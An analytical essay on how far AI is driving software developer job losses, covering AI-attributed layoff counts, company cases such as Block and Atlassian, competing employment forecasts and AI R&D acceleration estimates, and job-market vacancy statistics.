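Employers increasingly cite AI when they cut jobs. The usual count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies pay to help dismissed staff find new work. International Business Times reports that American employers cited AI in 121,401 announced cuts from January to October 2026, more than twice the 54,836 in all of 2025. November added 20,992, bringing the year's total to 142,393, or 21% of all announced cuts, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on the firm's figures.

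Challenger's researchers compile their count from public statements and government filings, according to HR Dive, and from state labour departments' mass-layoff data, according to CME Group (2026). The researchers record the reason the employer gives and don't check whether it is true. The AI figure covers every occupation, including recruiters, sales staff and factory workers as well as developers.

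Announced cuts also don't always become layoffs. Moeller (2009), in *Challenger Layoffs Remained High*, pointed out that employers achieve many of them through early retirement or by not replacing people who leave, and that some never happen. The cuts can also take years. In November 2026 the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*).

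The monthly number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies too much to reflect changes in what the tools can do. Employers cited AI in 38,579 cuts in May and 1,265 in October, although the tools had not become less capable. A few big announcements probably determine each month's total.

The count can also be too low. In the first half of 2025, employers attributed only 75 cuts to AI and 20,000 to technology more broadly. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, suspected at the time that some of the 20,000 were also due to AI. The AI figure had passed 54,000 by the end of that year, and part of the increase may come from employers becoming more willing to cite AI. The count also misses junior jobs that companies leave unfilled without an announcement, which is the kind of loss the payroll study found.

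Other data show no wave of layoffs. Employers announced 41% fewer job cuts overall in the first eleven months of 2026 than a year earlier, although Blumenfeld reports that cuts in the technology sector rose 16% to 178,450. First-time claims for US unemployment benefits fell in July to their lowest weekly level since 1969, according to a Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times (2026).

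### Why a company might name AI

A company can present layoffs as progress if it says AI has made its staff more productive, whereas blaming over-hiring means admitting a mistake. The consultancy Oxford Economics, quoted in Fortune (2026), suspects that some firms "dress up layoffs as a good news story". Forrester, a market research firm, calls this "AI-washing" and also uses the term for layoffs made in the hope of AI gains that haven't arrived yet. Many of the companies announcing such cuts have no tested AI system ready to do the work, according to the Forrester forecast quoted in Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?*.

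AI-related announcements often fail to please investors. The Financial Times found that share prices rose the next day after fewer than half of those made in the past year. Over the following thirty trading days, the companies' shares did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq index. Executives may still expect their share price to rise, since shares in some companies, including Block, did jump.

Other companies cut staff to pay for AI. Chips, data centres and AI specialists are expensive, and salaries are one of the few large costs that a software company can reduce quickly. These workers lose their jobs because of spending on AI, but no AI system takes over their work. Andy Challenger told CBS News in April that "the money for those roles" was being replaced whether or not AI was replacing the jobs, according to International Business Times.

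### Block, Atlassian and Autodesk

Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, made one of the deepest cuts. In its *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* (26 February 2026), co-founder Jack Dorsey announced that the company would shrink from more than 10,000 people to just under 6,000. He wrote that "intelligence tools" allowed a much smaller team to do more and do it better.

Some evidence supports him. Block's gross profit was growing quickly, so the company was not in distress, and it had built its own AI tool, Goose. In *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*, Estrada (2026) reports that the finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, credited such tools with giving leaders confidence that smaller teams could handle substantial projects.

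But Block had been trying to shrink for years. According to The Decoder, it capped its headcount at 12,000 in November 2023. The Decoder also relays an X user's count that the workforce grew from 3,900 to 12,500 in the three years to December 2022. *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported a smaller round of cuts less than three weeks before the letter. In a post that Fox Business quotes, Dorsey admitted that Block had over-hired during the pandemic but said it had corrected this in mid-2024. If the X user's count is right, Block still has about 50% more people than it had in 2019.

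Dorsey has also described how he and his colleagues arrived at the number. They asked how few people they needed to keep the service running, satisfy regulators and keep their promises to investors, according to Fortune (2026). A company could ask that in any year, with or without AI. They also asked how many people Block would need if they were building it today with the latest tools, and AI clearly affects the answer to that question. Outsiders can't tell how much of the 40% cut came from each question, but AI probably let Dorsey cut much further than he would have to correct over-hiring alone.

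Atlassian gave a more mixed explanation for its 1,600 layoffs, about a tenth of its workforce. More than 900 were in software research and development, so developers probably bore much of the loss. The chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, told staff it would be "disingenuous to pretend" that AI didn't change the skills and the number of roles the company needed (Carey, 2026, *Atlassian Cuts 10 Percent Of Workforce As AI Reshapes Software*). He also said the cuts would "self-fund" more spending on AI and on sales to large companies.

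The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO* (2026) reports that Atlassian's shares had lost more than half their value since January because investors feared that AI agents would make software like Atlassian's unnecessary. Cannon-Brookes had earlier predicted that the company would employ more engineers in five years' time. AI therefore contributed to these layoffs in at least two ways that don't require it to write any code. Investors feared its effect on Atlassian's business, and the company spent money on it that could have gone to salaries.

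Autodesk, which makes design software, also said it was moving money towards AI when it announced about 1,000 job cuts in January. Most of the cuts were in sales, so coding agents can't have replaced many of those workers.

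## Two forecasts: more developers or far fewer

People who have studied how many developers companies will want in 2030 give opposite answers, and employment records up to 2026 can't show who is right. James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, expects AI to make software cheaper and so create more work for developers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to take over much of entry-level office work. The AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI progress, thinks AI may be able to do all office work before 2028.

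### Cheaper software, more developers

At the end of March 2026, when some people were predicting mass layoffs of developers within the year, Bessen (2026) tried to explain why the jobs were still there. The number of American developers had grown by more than 400,000 since the release of ChatGPT, to a record 2.5 million in February.

Bessen accepts that AI saves labour. He cites case studies in which developers using AI each produced 30%, 50% or even more additional software. But people also buy more software when it costs less. A chain of dental clinics quoted $300,000 for a booking system might keep using spreadsheets. At $100,000 it might order the system, giving a software company work that would not otherwise have existed. AI also helps developers improve existing products and invent new ones. If customers' purchases grow faster than output per developer, employers need more developers,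 even though each program takes less labour.

Bessen points out that developers have been getting more productive for decades, through automated testing, cloud computing, open-source software and several new ways of organising their work. Between 2003 and 2025 the amount of software per developer rose by 150%, yet the profession grew, so he finds it hard to see why a further gain of 50% would shrink it.

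Bessen says the pattern could reverse if customers run out of uses for new or better software, as buyers eventually did with cloth, or if AI can produce software without any human labour. He thinks neither is close, because people still have to design new products and check that the software matches the design. He therefore calls mass unemployment among developers unlikely soon, though he expects many of them will have to change roles and learn new skills.

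### Where Bessen's growth rates come from

Bessen uses the number of developers and the real output of software. The number of developers comes from the household survey, the larger of the two official counts. Real output is the value of the software produced in the United States, adjusted for changes in price. For example, if sales rise by 5% in a year while the price of comparable software falls by 4%, real output grows by about 9%. Output per developer, which is real output divided by the number of developers, grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Real output grew by about 9.3% a year.

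The 9.3% annual growth in output is probably the average since 2003, which would mean output grew sevenfold in 22 years. If the figure applied only to the years since 2022, when output per developer grew 6.0% a year, the workforce would have grown about 3% a year, but the household survey shows more than 5%.

Price adjustment is the hardest part of this, because software has no fixed unit. When a company charges 10% more for a new version, statisticians must judge how much of the increase pays for a better product. A mistake distorts measured real output and output per developer.

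Bessen calls his evidence preliminary because the recent series covers only three years of growth. One odd year could move the average a lot. The acceleration is also small. Three years at 6.0% instead of 3.9% leaves output per developer about 6% above its old path, far below the gains in the case studies. Perhaps few companies were getting such gains by 2025, or perhaps writing code faster doesn't get much more software to customers. Some of the 6% may not come from AI. For example, a company that moves work to Bangalore may report more output for each developer it still has in America.

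The rise of 400,000 is also imprecise. The household survey has a 7% margin of error, so the true increase between the two months could be anywhere from roughly 160,000 to 640,000 developers. Even the low end is strong evidence that AI had not shrunk the profession by early 2026. But most of the growth happened while developers were using chatbots and coding assistants, and the coding agent Claude Code still made only a small share of GitHub's code changes in February 2026. Bessen's data are therefore weak evidence about a market in which agents do whole tasks.

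### Why the large losses might still be ahead

Those who expect large losses can accept nearly everything Bessen reports about the past but doubt that it applies to agents. Testing tools and cloud services made developers faster, but people still had to write the programs, so every extra order for software meant more work for people. An agent can write the program itself, so when the dental clinics order their booking system, the new work may go to the agent.

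AI companies may show what will happen at other employers, since AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Most other employers have only begun to reorganize their work around agents, and few companies of Block's size have cut staff as deeply as Block did. On this view, employment looks healthy in 2026 because companies still have the teams, approval procedures and budgets they had before agents, and jobs will be lost as companies change these.

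Amodei gave the best-known forecast in a May 2025 interview with the news site Axios. He said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeated the warning and explained why he expects AI to differ from earlier technologies. It is improving so fast that in about two years models went from struggling with a single line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers. It also improves at many kinds of office work at once, so a developer who retrains as a financial analyst may find AI doing that job as well. And when a model is bad at something, its makers can often fix that in the next version.

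Amodei's company sells coding agents, so his prediction that they will replace half of all beginners also serves as advertising. So far, new claims for US unemployment benefits have been low and show no sign of the unemployment he described. But more than three years of his forecast range remain, and the payroll studies did find losses among beginners, where he expected them.

His co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Automating AI Research* (2026), a May issue of his newsletter Import AI, that there is at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement. He called this a reluctant view. Building AI systems involves a lot of software development, so a system that could do it would presumably be able to do most developers' jobs.

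### The AI Futures Project's November update

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines one milestone, the "Automated Coder", as AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

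A company that reached this point might still keep all its engineers if they added something to what the AI could do alone. The definition compares engineers without AI to AI without engineers, but a real company can use both.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) added a new way to estimate when the milestone will arrive. They start from how much faster AI makes engineers at AI companies and assume that this gain keeps doubling at a steady rate until the speed-up reaches the level they associate with an Automated Coder. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and successive doublings bring them to 2, 3 and then 5 times their original speed. Their forecast dates hardly changed that month.

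On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They wrote that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so good that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world with no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

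The main reason was a study of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining the company's test results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of that outcome below 4% in their most aggressive forecast.

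They then projected when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Simple extrapolations of recent trends gave dates from the middle of 2027 to the middle of 2028. Their own model, restricted to the cases that match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. The model gives an earlier date than simply extrapolating AI's research judgement because it usually starts from a higher estimate of that judgement and includes AI speeding up the work of improving AI.

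The evidence behind these forecasts is thin in places. METR's estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the team analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The forecasting model was badly wrong within three months, and it could be wrong again in either direction.

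The prediction is also about what AI will be able to do. Even if such systems arrive in 2027, employers would still have to buy them, trust them and reorganise around them before many developers lost their jobs.

### Whether organisations can change that fast

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, object mainly to that last step. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that how quickly society changes will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt than on progress in the technology. Their example is medicine, where AI may find promising drugs faster while clinical trials still take years because of regulations and safety risks.

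Narayanan and Kapoor developed the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to raise productivity in factories because owners first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. In June 2026 they applied the argument to software in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. They chose software engineering because AI is most capable there, so large job losses should show up there first.

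Some evidence from software supports them. The asset manager Robeco's newsletter *Code vs. ship* summarises a May 2026 paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research in which AI enabled developers to write or edit nearly 300% more code files but raised the number of software products released by only 30%. Review may explain part of the difference. Hale (2026) reports in *AI agents are great at writing new code* that checking the code is becoming the next bottleneck.

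Software is nevertheless a poor fit for the claim that organisations change slowly. AI use among Stack Overflow's respondents nearly doubled in two years, and a developer can start using an agent without anyone redesigning a building. Software development is probably the occupation most able to change faster than the electricity comparison suggests.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI is as close to automating research as the forecasters think. They see a "growing chasm" between how well it does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote in their tests. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI report a similar result. They asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best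 attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments costing thousands of dollars.

These results are stronger evidence against the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 than against Amodei's forecast. Most developers build and repair ordinary software rather than invent training techniques, and a company could cut those jobs long before AI could do original research.

The forecasters reply that the important changes can happen inside a handful of AI companies, without hospitals or banks having to reorganise first. METR's team looked for obstacles that would stop the acceleration over the next year and, as Lorica reports, found no obvious ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the team saw no strong diminishing returns either. The forecasters also argue that once AI outperforms top experts at virtually everything,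 it can do the reviewing, planning and reorganising that now hold companies back. Amodei answered in his January essay that companies are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology, and that where established firms are slow, start-ups will either help them adopt it or take their customers.

His point about start-ups is stronger for software than for medicine, since a new software company doesn't need a clinical trial. METR's finding is harder to generalize, because Anthropic is a young company whose staff build the tools they use. A lack of bottlenecks there is weak evidence that an insurer with forty-year-old systems and a regulator to satisfy would have none.

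### The human share of the work

Even AI companies still rely on people. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The safety report for its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) model found that AI research had not accelerated significantly from end to end, and that people were still involved although some parts of the work were becoming automatic.

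The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true if AI helps with many steps while people still limit the overall speed. Anthropic may be further along. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the company told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its Anthropic study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

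The 88% is only partly reassuring for developers because it is a share of changes, not of hours worked. A change counts the same whether an engineer spent a day on it or typed two sentences of instructions. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month, and each used to take a person an hour. If 12 now need nobody and the other 88 take ten minutes each, people are still involved in 88% of the changes, but their work has dropped from 100 hours a month to about 15.

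The whole team would stay busy only if its customers wanted nearly seven times as many changes. At the growth rate Bessen reports, software output takes about 22 years to grow that much. If the saving in labour also took 22 years, the team would keep its jobs, which is roughly what happened in the history Bessen relies on. If it took three years, demand would have to grow several times faster than it ever has in his data. The two forecasts therefore differ on whether demand for software will grow faster than the labour needed for each piece of it shrinks.

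## How many jobs there are for each developer looking for one

Both forecasts cover the next few years, but people also disagree about the present. In December 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described a struggling technology industry in which unemployment had been rising since May. A year later, CompTIA's *Technology workforce grows outside the tech sector* (2026) reported that employers were adding technology workers and that hiring was well above the previous year's level. The newspaper's figures also came from CompTIA, which sells IT training and certificates. The market had therefore improved by CompTIA's measures, but it is unclear by how much or whether beginners benefited.

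CompTIA benefits when people want to work in technology, so its optimistic conclusions need checking. But its data come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and Lightcast's database of job advertisements, and it called hiring "stuck" when the numbers were poor.

### Employment and unemployment

The latest household survey count of American developers, which Bessen used, is 2.5 million for February 2026. For later months, the nearest substitute is CompTIA's group of technology occupations, which also includes systems engineers, security analysts and support staff. CompTIA counted more than 6.6 million people in these occupations across all industries in December 2025.

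The monthly changes in this group are too erratic to mean much. Employment fell by 118,000 in March, according to CIO Dive, and rose by 260,000 in April, according to CompTIA (2026). The April rise would be 4% of the whole group. In October the gain was a more believable 26,000, according to the CompTIA release carried by Targeted News Service.

Unemployment in these occupations was 4.0% in November 2025 and 3.9% in March 2026. By July it had dropped to 2.8%, compared with 4.3% for the whole country, as the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS reported in *美国就业市场整体下滑，但科技行业逆势增岗，软件开发岗最多* (2026).

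These rates come from the household survey, whose sample of 60,000 households probably includes about 2,100 technology workers. A rate of 2.8% therefore means roughly 60 people in the sample were unemployed, with a margin of error of about 0.7 points either way. The fall from June's 2.9% is too small to distinguish from chance. The fall from November's 4.0% is just large enough that chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but CompTIA uses rates that aren't seasonally adjusted, so part of that fall may be seasonal.

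### Advertisements for software jobs

In July 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported that American advertisements for software developers had risen almost 15% since late February 2025, while advertisements for all jobs had fallen 7%. Advertisements overall were back to about their February 2020 level, but those for software developers were still 27.5% below it.

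Indeed sets its index of US software development job postings at 100 on 1 February 2020 and adjusts it for seasonal patterns from 2017 to 2019, according to *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, a page in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database. The index was 66 in early February 2025 and about 72.5 by the summer of 2026. It would have to rise another 38% to return to 100, which would take about three years at the recent pace.

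Part of the shortfall may come from developers resigning less often, which leaves companies with fewer jobs to refill. There are more developers than in 2020, so the number of job ads per developer has fallen by more than 27.5%.

Indeed Hiring Lab measured the rise from the launch of the coding agent Claude Code. It called the timing a coincidence "that cannot be ignored", but warned that correlation isn't causation. The index kept falling until May 2025, almost three months after the launch. Measuring from that low point would make the recovery look larger and its link to Claude Code weaker.

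Most of the recovery was in senior roles, which made up 71% of the increase in software job advertisements between May 2025 and May 2026. Jobs with AI in the title made up 37%, and some of those were also senior roles. How much the other advertisements grew depends on what share were senior in May 2025. If half were senior and the total rose 15%, senior advertisements grew by about 21% and all others by about 9%. If 71% were already senior, both groups grew at the same rate.

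Job advertisements have also recovered in other occupations with high AI exposure. From 2022 to 2026, advertisements generally fell further in more exposed occupations, but over the last of those years they generally rose the most in those occupations. Some of that rise would be expected in any rebound, since the occupations that fell furthest had the most to recover.

Newer figures mostly show a continued rise. CompTIA's *Tech Jobs Report* (2026) counted 57,386 advertisements for developers in May and 46,082 in July. That drop of about a fifth may be a summer lull or a real pause. By September, employers' demand for all technology workers had reached a three-year high, according to CompTIA (2026).

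### Why the industry looks weaker than the occupation

Official figures on openings and layoffs make technology look worse because the government collects them by industry. The nearest category is "information", which covers newspapers, film studios, broadcasters and telephone companies as well as software publishers and data centres.

The information industry had 116,000 openings in September 2026, or 4.1% of all its filled and unfilled jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job openings levels and rates by industry and region, seasonally adjusted*. It had 119,000 a year earlier and 78,000 in July 2026. The drop and recovery may be noise, because the industry is small and the survey is imprecise. The smallest statistically significant monthly change is about 52,000 openings, according to the bureau's *Job openings estimated rate and level changes*, and September's gain was 25,000.

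Layoffs are a clearer sign of trouble. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges levels and rates by industry and region, seasonally adjusted* shows that information employers laid off or dismissed 1.7% of their staff in September, up from 1.3% a year before. The rate across all industries was 1.0%. Indeed Hiring Lab reported a higher rate for information in March, 2.4%, up from 1.3% a year earlier, the largest increase in any sector.

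These rates are noisy too. The March rate was half a point above February's, but a change must be at least 0.7 points to be statistically significant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges estimated rate and level changes*. We can reasonably conclude that the information industry has had a higher layoff rate than most industries all year, but not that the rate rose or fell in any particular month.

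Most technology workers are employed outside the information industry. That industry has about 2.7 million employees, judging by its 46,000 layoffs at a rate of 1.7%, and they include journalists and camera crews. By comparison, 6.6 million people work in technology occupations. Companies that write custom software for clients are classified under "professional and business services", and CompTIA counts 2.4 million people in IT services and custom software. In May, employers in professional, scientific and technical services placed 77,799 advertisements for technology jobs, compared with 32,504 from manufacturers and 20,063 from information and media companies.

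When a software company lays off developers and a bank or a manufacturer hires them, the software industry loses jobs but the total number of employed developers doesn't fall. That appears to have happened in August, when technology companies cut staff while technology employment across the economy rose, according to CompTIA's *Technology occupations grow across US economy despite staffing pullback at tech companies* (2026). Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, told CIO Dive in the spring that companies outside the technology sector might now be able to hire people they previously lost to the big technology firms.

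An industry's job losses can also have little to do with developers. Technology companies lost about 20,000 jobs in January, and telephone companies accounted for 15,000 of them, according to a CompTIA release that HRTech Cube reprinted. In July, by contrast, technology companies added 3,700 jobs while technology occupations lost 26,000.

Job openings outside the information industry were strong in October. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that national openings reached 4.6% of all jobs, the highest rate since May 2024, with some of the largest gains in office work that seems vulnerable to AI. The reported rise of 162,000 openings in finance and insurance is hard to believe. The bureau had put that sector's September total at 289,000, so openings would have grown by more than half in a month, and a later revision may well shrink the gain.

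### A vacancy ratio for technology workers

None of these series compares the number of jobs with the number of people looking. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *There was 1.0 unemployed person per job opening in May 2026* (2026) makes that comparison for the whole economy, dividing 7.3 million unemployed people by 7.6 million openings. The ratio was 0.5 for most of 2022 and has stayed between 0.9 and 1.1 since April 2024.

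A similar ratio for technology occupations takes two steps. CompTIA publishes unemployment as a rate, so the first step is to turn the rate into a number of people. If E people have jobs and the unemployment rate is u, the number unemployed is E × u ÷ (1 − u). For July 2026 that is 6.6 million × 0.028 ÷ 0.972, or about 190,000. (The 6.6 million dates from December, but an error of 200,000 in it would change the answer by only 3%.)

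The second step is to divide the 190,000 unemployed technology workers by the number of job advertisements. CompTIA counted about 603,000 active technology advertisements in July, which gives 0.32 unemployed workers per advertisement, or about three advertisements for each unemployed worker. By this measure, the market looks three times as tight as the national one.

The comparison is unfair because the bureau counts openings on one day, the last business day of the month, while CompTIA's total appears to include every advertisement that was up at any time during the month. Nearly 260,000 of July's 603,000 advertisements were new, so about 343,000 were already up when the month began. Counting only those gives 0.55 unemployed people per advertisement. The smaller count is also more plausible because it would make unfilled jobs about 5% of all technology jobs, close to the national 4.4% for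 July, whereas 603,000 would make them more than 8%.

The same calculation for earlier months, using the figures for November from CompTIA, shows how the market changed:

| Month | Unemployed technology workers | Advertisements during the month | New that month | Already up at the start | Unemployed people per advertisement already up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | 275,000 | 436,000 | 174,000 | 262,000 | 1.05 |
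| December 2025 | 225,000 | 380,000 | 162,000 | 218,000 | 1.03 |
| April 2026 | 239,000 | 575,000 | 271,000 | 304,000 | 0.79 |
| July 2026 | 190,000 | 603,000 | 260,000 | 343,000 | 0.55 |

In late 2025 the market for technology workers was about as slack as the national market, which had 1.1 unemployed people per job opening. By July it was much tighter. Sampling error in the unemployment rate alone could put the July ratio anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, but even 0.7 is well below the November figure. Some of the improvement is probably seasonal, since employers tend to advertise fewer jobs at the end of the year.

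These occupations also include many people who aren't developers, and the ratio for developers alone could be higher or lower.

### People and advertisements the ratio gets wrong

Some of the advertisements are for jobs that don't exist. The same job can also be advertised several times, by the employer and by one or more recruitment agencies. Lightcast removes duplicates, but it can't easily spot two differently worded advertisements for one job. Administrative and support services, the industry that includes staffing agencies, placed 32,850 technology advertisements in May, more than any other industry except professional and technical services. This is less of a problem for the national ratio, because the bureau asks employers how many openings they have.

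The count of 190,000 unemployed people is also too low, mainly because it leaves out computer science graduates who have never had a technology job. The national ratio includes them.

Unemployment rates by degree do include such people. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that 6.1% of recent computer science graduates and 7.5% of recent computer engineering graduates were unemployed in 2023. Both rates are more than double the 2.8% for technology occupations in July 2026. The years differ, and new graduates in most subjects take a while to find work, but the occupational rate clearly leaves out a group that is doing worse.

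If 60,000 graduates looking for their first technology job are added to the July count, there are 250,000 unemployed people for 343,000 advertisements, or 0.73 per advertisement instead of 0.55. If a quarter of the advertisements are also duplicates or have no job behind them, 257,000 remain and the ratio rises to 0.97. The 60,000 and the one-quarter share are both invented, but neither is extreme, and together they raise the ratio in technology to the level of the rest of the economy.

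The market could be much worse than that for graduates. Only about 20% of technology advertisements in May asked for three years' experience or less, according to CompTIA. That share of the 343,000 is about 69,000 advertisements, and the 60,000 graduates would compete for them with every junior who had lost a job. Another 34% of advertisements gave no experience requirement, so beginners could apply for some of those, in competition with more experienced applicants.

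People who gave up and took other work are missing from the count of job seekers too. In July, employment in technology occupations fell by 26,000, and the unemployment rate in those occupations fell slightly. Some workers may have left for other work or stopped looking, which lowers the unemployment rate without anyone finding a technology job. CBINEWS instead takes the figures as a sign that technology workers who lose their jobs are finding new ones quickly, but if those were technology jobs, employment in those occupations would not have fallen. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

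The ratio also leaves out applicants who already have jobs. If 5% of employed technology workers were looking for a new one, that would add 330,000 people, and there would have been 1.5 seekers per advertisement in July. Competition from these applicants makes each application less likely to succeed, and may explain why developers report sending out hundreds of them even though the ratio is low. But an employed developer who moves also leaves a job open, so the move reduces the number of jobs for the unemployed only if the old employer leaves that job empty or gives the work to a coding agent.

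The same count of 190,000 unemployed could result from many people becoming unemployed each month and searching for a few weeks, or from fewer becoming unemployed and searching for most of a year. Ullrich told CIO Dive that the risk of becoming unemployed had hardly risen, but finding a new job had become much harder in many sectors. In March, more than a quarter of unemployed Americans had been out of work for over six months.

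### Software jobs in other countries

Indeed Hiring Lab also compared six large economies from January 2025 to June 2026. Software development's share of all job advertisements rose in most of them, with the most consistent increases in English-speaking countries. France and Germany were the exceptions, and in Germany the share was still falling. Indeed Hiring Lab suggests that English-speaking countries may have adopted coding agents earlier. They also have many of the world's technology companies, which could explain the pattern even if agents had no effect.

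This comparison uses shares, which can mislead when the total is falling. If a country's job advertisements drop from 1,000 to 800 and its software advertisements drop from 50 to 44, software's share rises from 5% to 5.5% even though developers have fewer jobs to apply for. In the United States, software's share rose by about 24% in the same period as the 15% increase, and roughly a third of that rise came from the decline in other advertisements.

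A rising share therefore suggests that developers' prospects have improved relative to other workers', but not necessarily that developers can find jobs more easily than before. Britain's official vacancy survey doesn't show whether they can there, because it also counts vacancies by industry, so a bank's opening for a developer is counted under finance.

### Signs that slack is rising

Job postings would probably fall first, as they did in 2022. An early warning would be a decline in Indeed's software index that lasted several months while postings for other jobs held steady. One weak month, such as July in CompTIA's count of developer postings, would not be enough.

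The number of unemployed people per job advertisement should be compared with the same month a year earlier, because neither the unemployment count nor the advertisement count is seasonally adjusted. A return from 0.55 to about 1.0 next July would be strong evidence of more slack in the job market. Smaller changes could be sampling noise, since the sample includes only about 60 unemployed people.

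Irwin reports that the share of workers nationally who quit fell to 2.1% in October, while layoffs stayed near record lows at 1%. If developers are also staying in their jobs, slack could rise for a year or more without any increase in layoffs.

The most useful figures on the job market for beginners are the unemployment rate of recent computer science graduates and the share of job ads open to people with three years' experience or less. If that share falls from 20% while the total number of ads rises, there will be more jobs for each experienced developer looking for one and fewer for each junior.

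## How much of the fall in junior hiring AI caused

American companies employ over 20% fewer developers aged 22 to 25 than they did in November 2022. Interest rates and over-hiring explain the start of that fall better than AI does, but they explain the fall since 2024 less well. Economists still dispute how many more beginners companies would have hired without AI coding tools.

Nobody can observe how much of the fall AI caused, so researchers estimate it using a comparison group, such as senior developers or companies that had not yet bought an AI tool. If the comparison group differs in something besides AI that affects hiring, the estimate includes the effect of that difference too.

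### Coders and the industries that employ them

In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto compared coders with the industries they work in. They count as a coder anyone in an occupation for which programming is an important skill, including software developers, computer programmers, database administrators and some scientists. The group has about 5.7 million people of all ages, so the study can show whether coders in general suffered but not whether beginners suffered most.

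A slump in the industries that employ coders would reduce coding jobs even if AI did nothing. To allow for this, Crane and Soto calculate how fast the number of coders would have grown if every industry had kept the same proportion of coders on its staff:

predicted growth = s₁ × g₁ + s₂ × g₂ + … + sₙ × gₙ

Here s₁ is the share of all coders who worked in industry 1 a month earlier, and g₁ is the growth since then in that industry's other jobs. Suppose 40% of coders work for software contractors, whose other jobs grow by 5%, and 60% work for banks, whose other jobs grow by 1%. Predicted growth is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 1% = 2.6%. If the number of coders actually grows by 1%, the 1.6-point shortfall comes from something that affects coders in particular.

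Before ChatGPT, the number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year, compared with 1.3% for private employment as a whole. Growth then slowed by 3.9 points, to about 1% a year. The slowdown in coders' industries accounts for less than 1 point of that drop, which leaves about 3 points a year specific to coders. Over three years, that adds up to roughly 500,000 jobs. Crane and Soto warn against concluding that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs, partly because many people who would have filled them probably found other work.

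The number of coders has kept growing, which fits Bessen's count of 400,000 additional developers since ChatGPT's release. Growth of 1% a year across all coding occupations would add only about 190,000 people over the same period, so the occupations other than developer probably shrank.

Crane and Soto ran the same calculation on the occupations least exposed to AI and mostly found no slowdown, which supports AI as the cause. The timing is less clear. The gap between actual and predicted employment widened significantly only in mid-2024, about when the payroll study's within-firm comparison began to show a notable fall. But a statistical test puts one break in the trend in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. Crane and Soto suspect that the test does not separate the end of the pandemic from the arrival of ChatGPT. The result also loses statistical significance in about half of their checks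 that use a somewhat stricter or looser definition of a coder.

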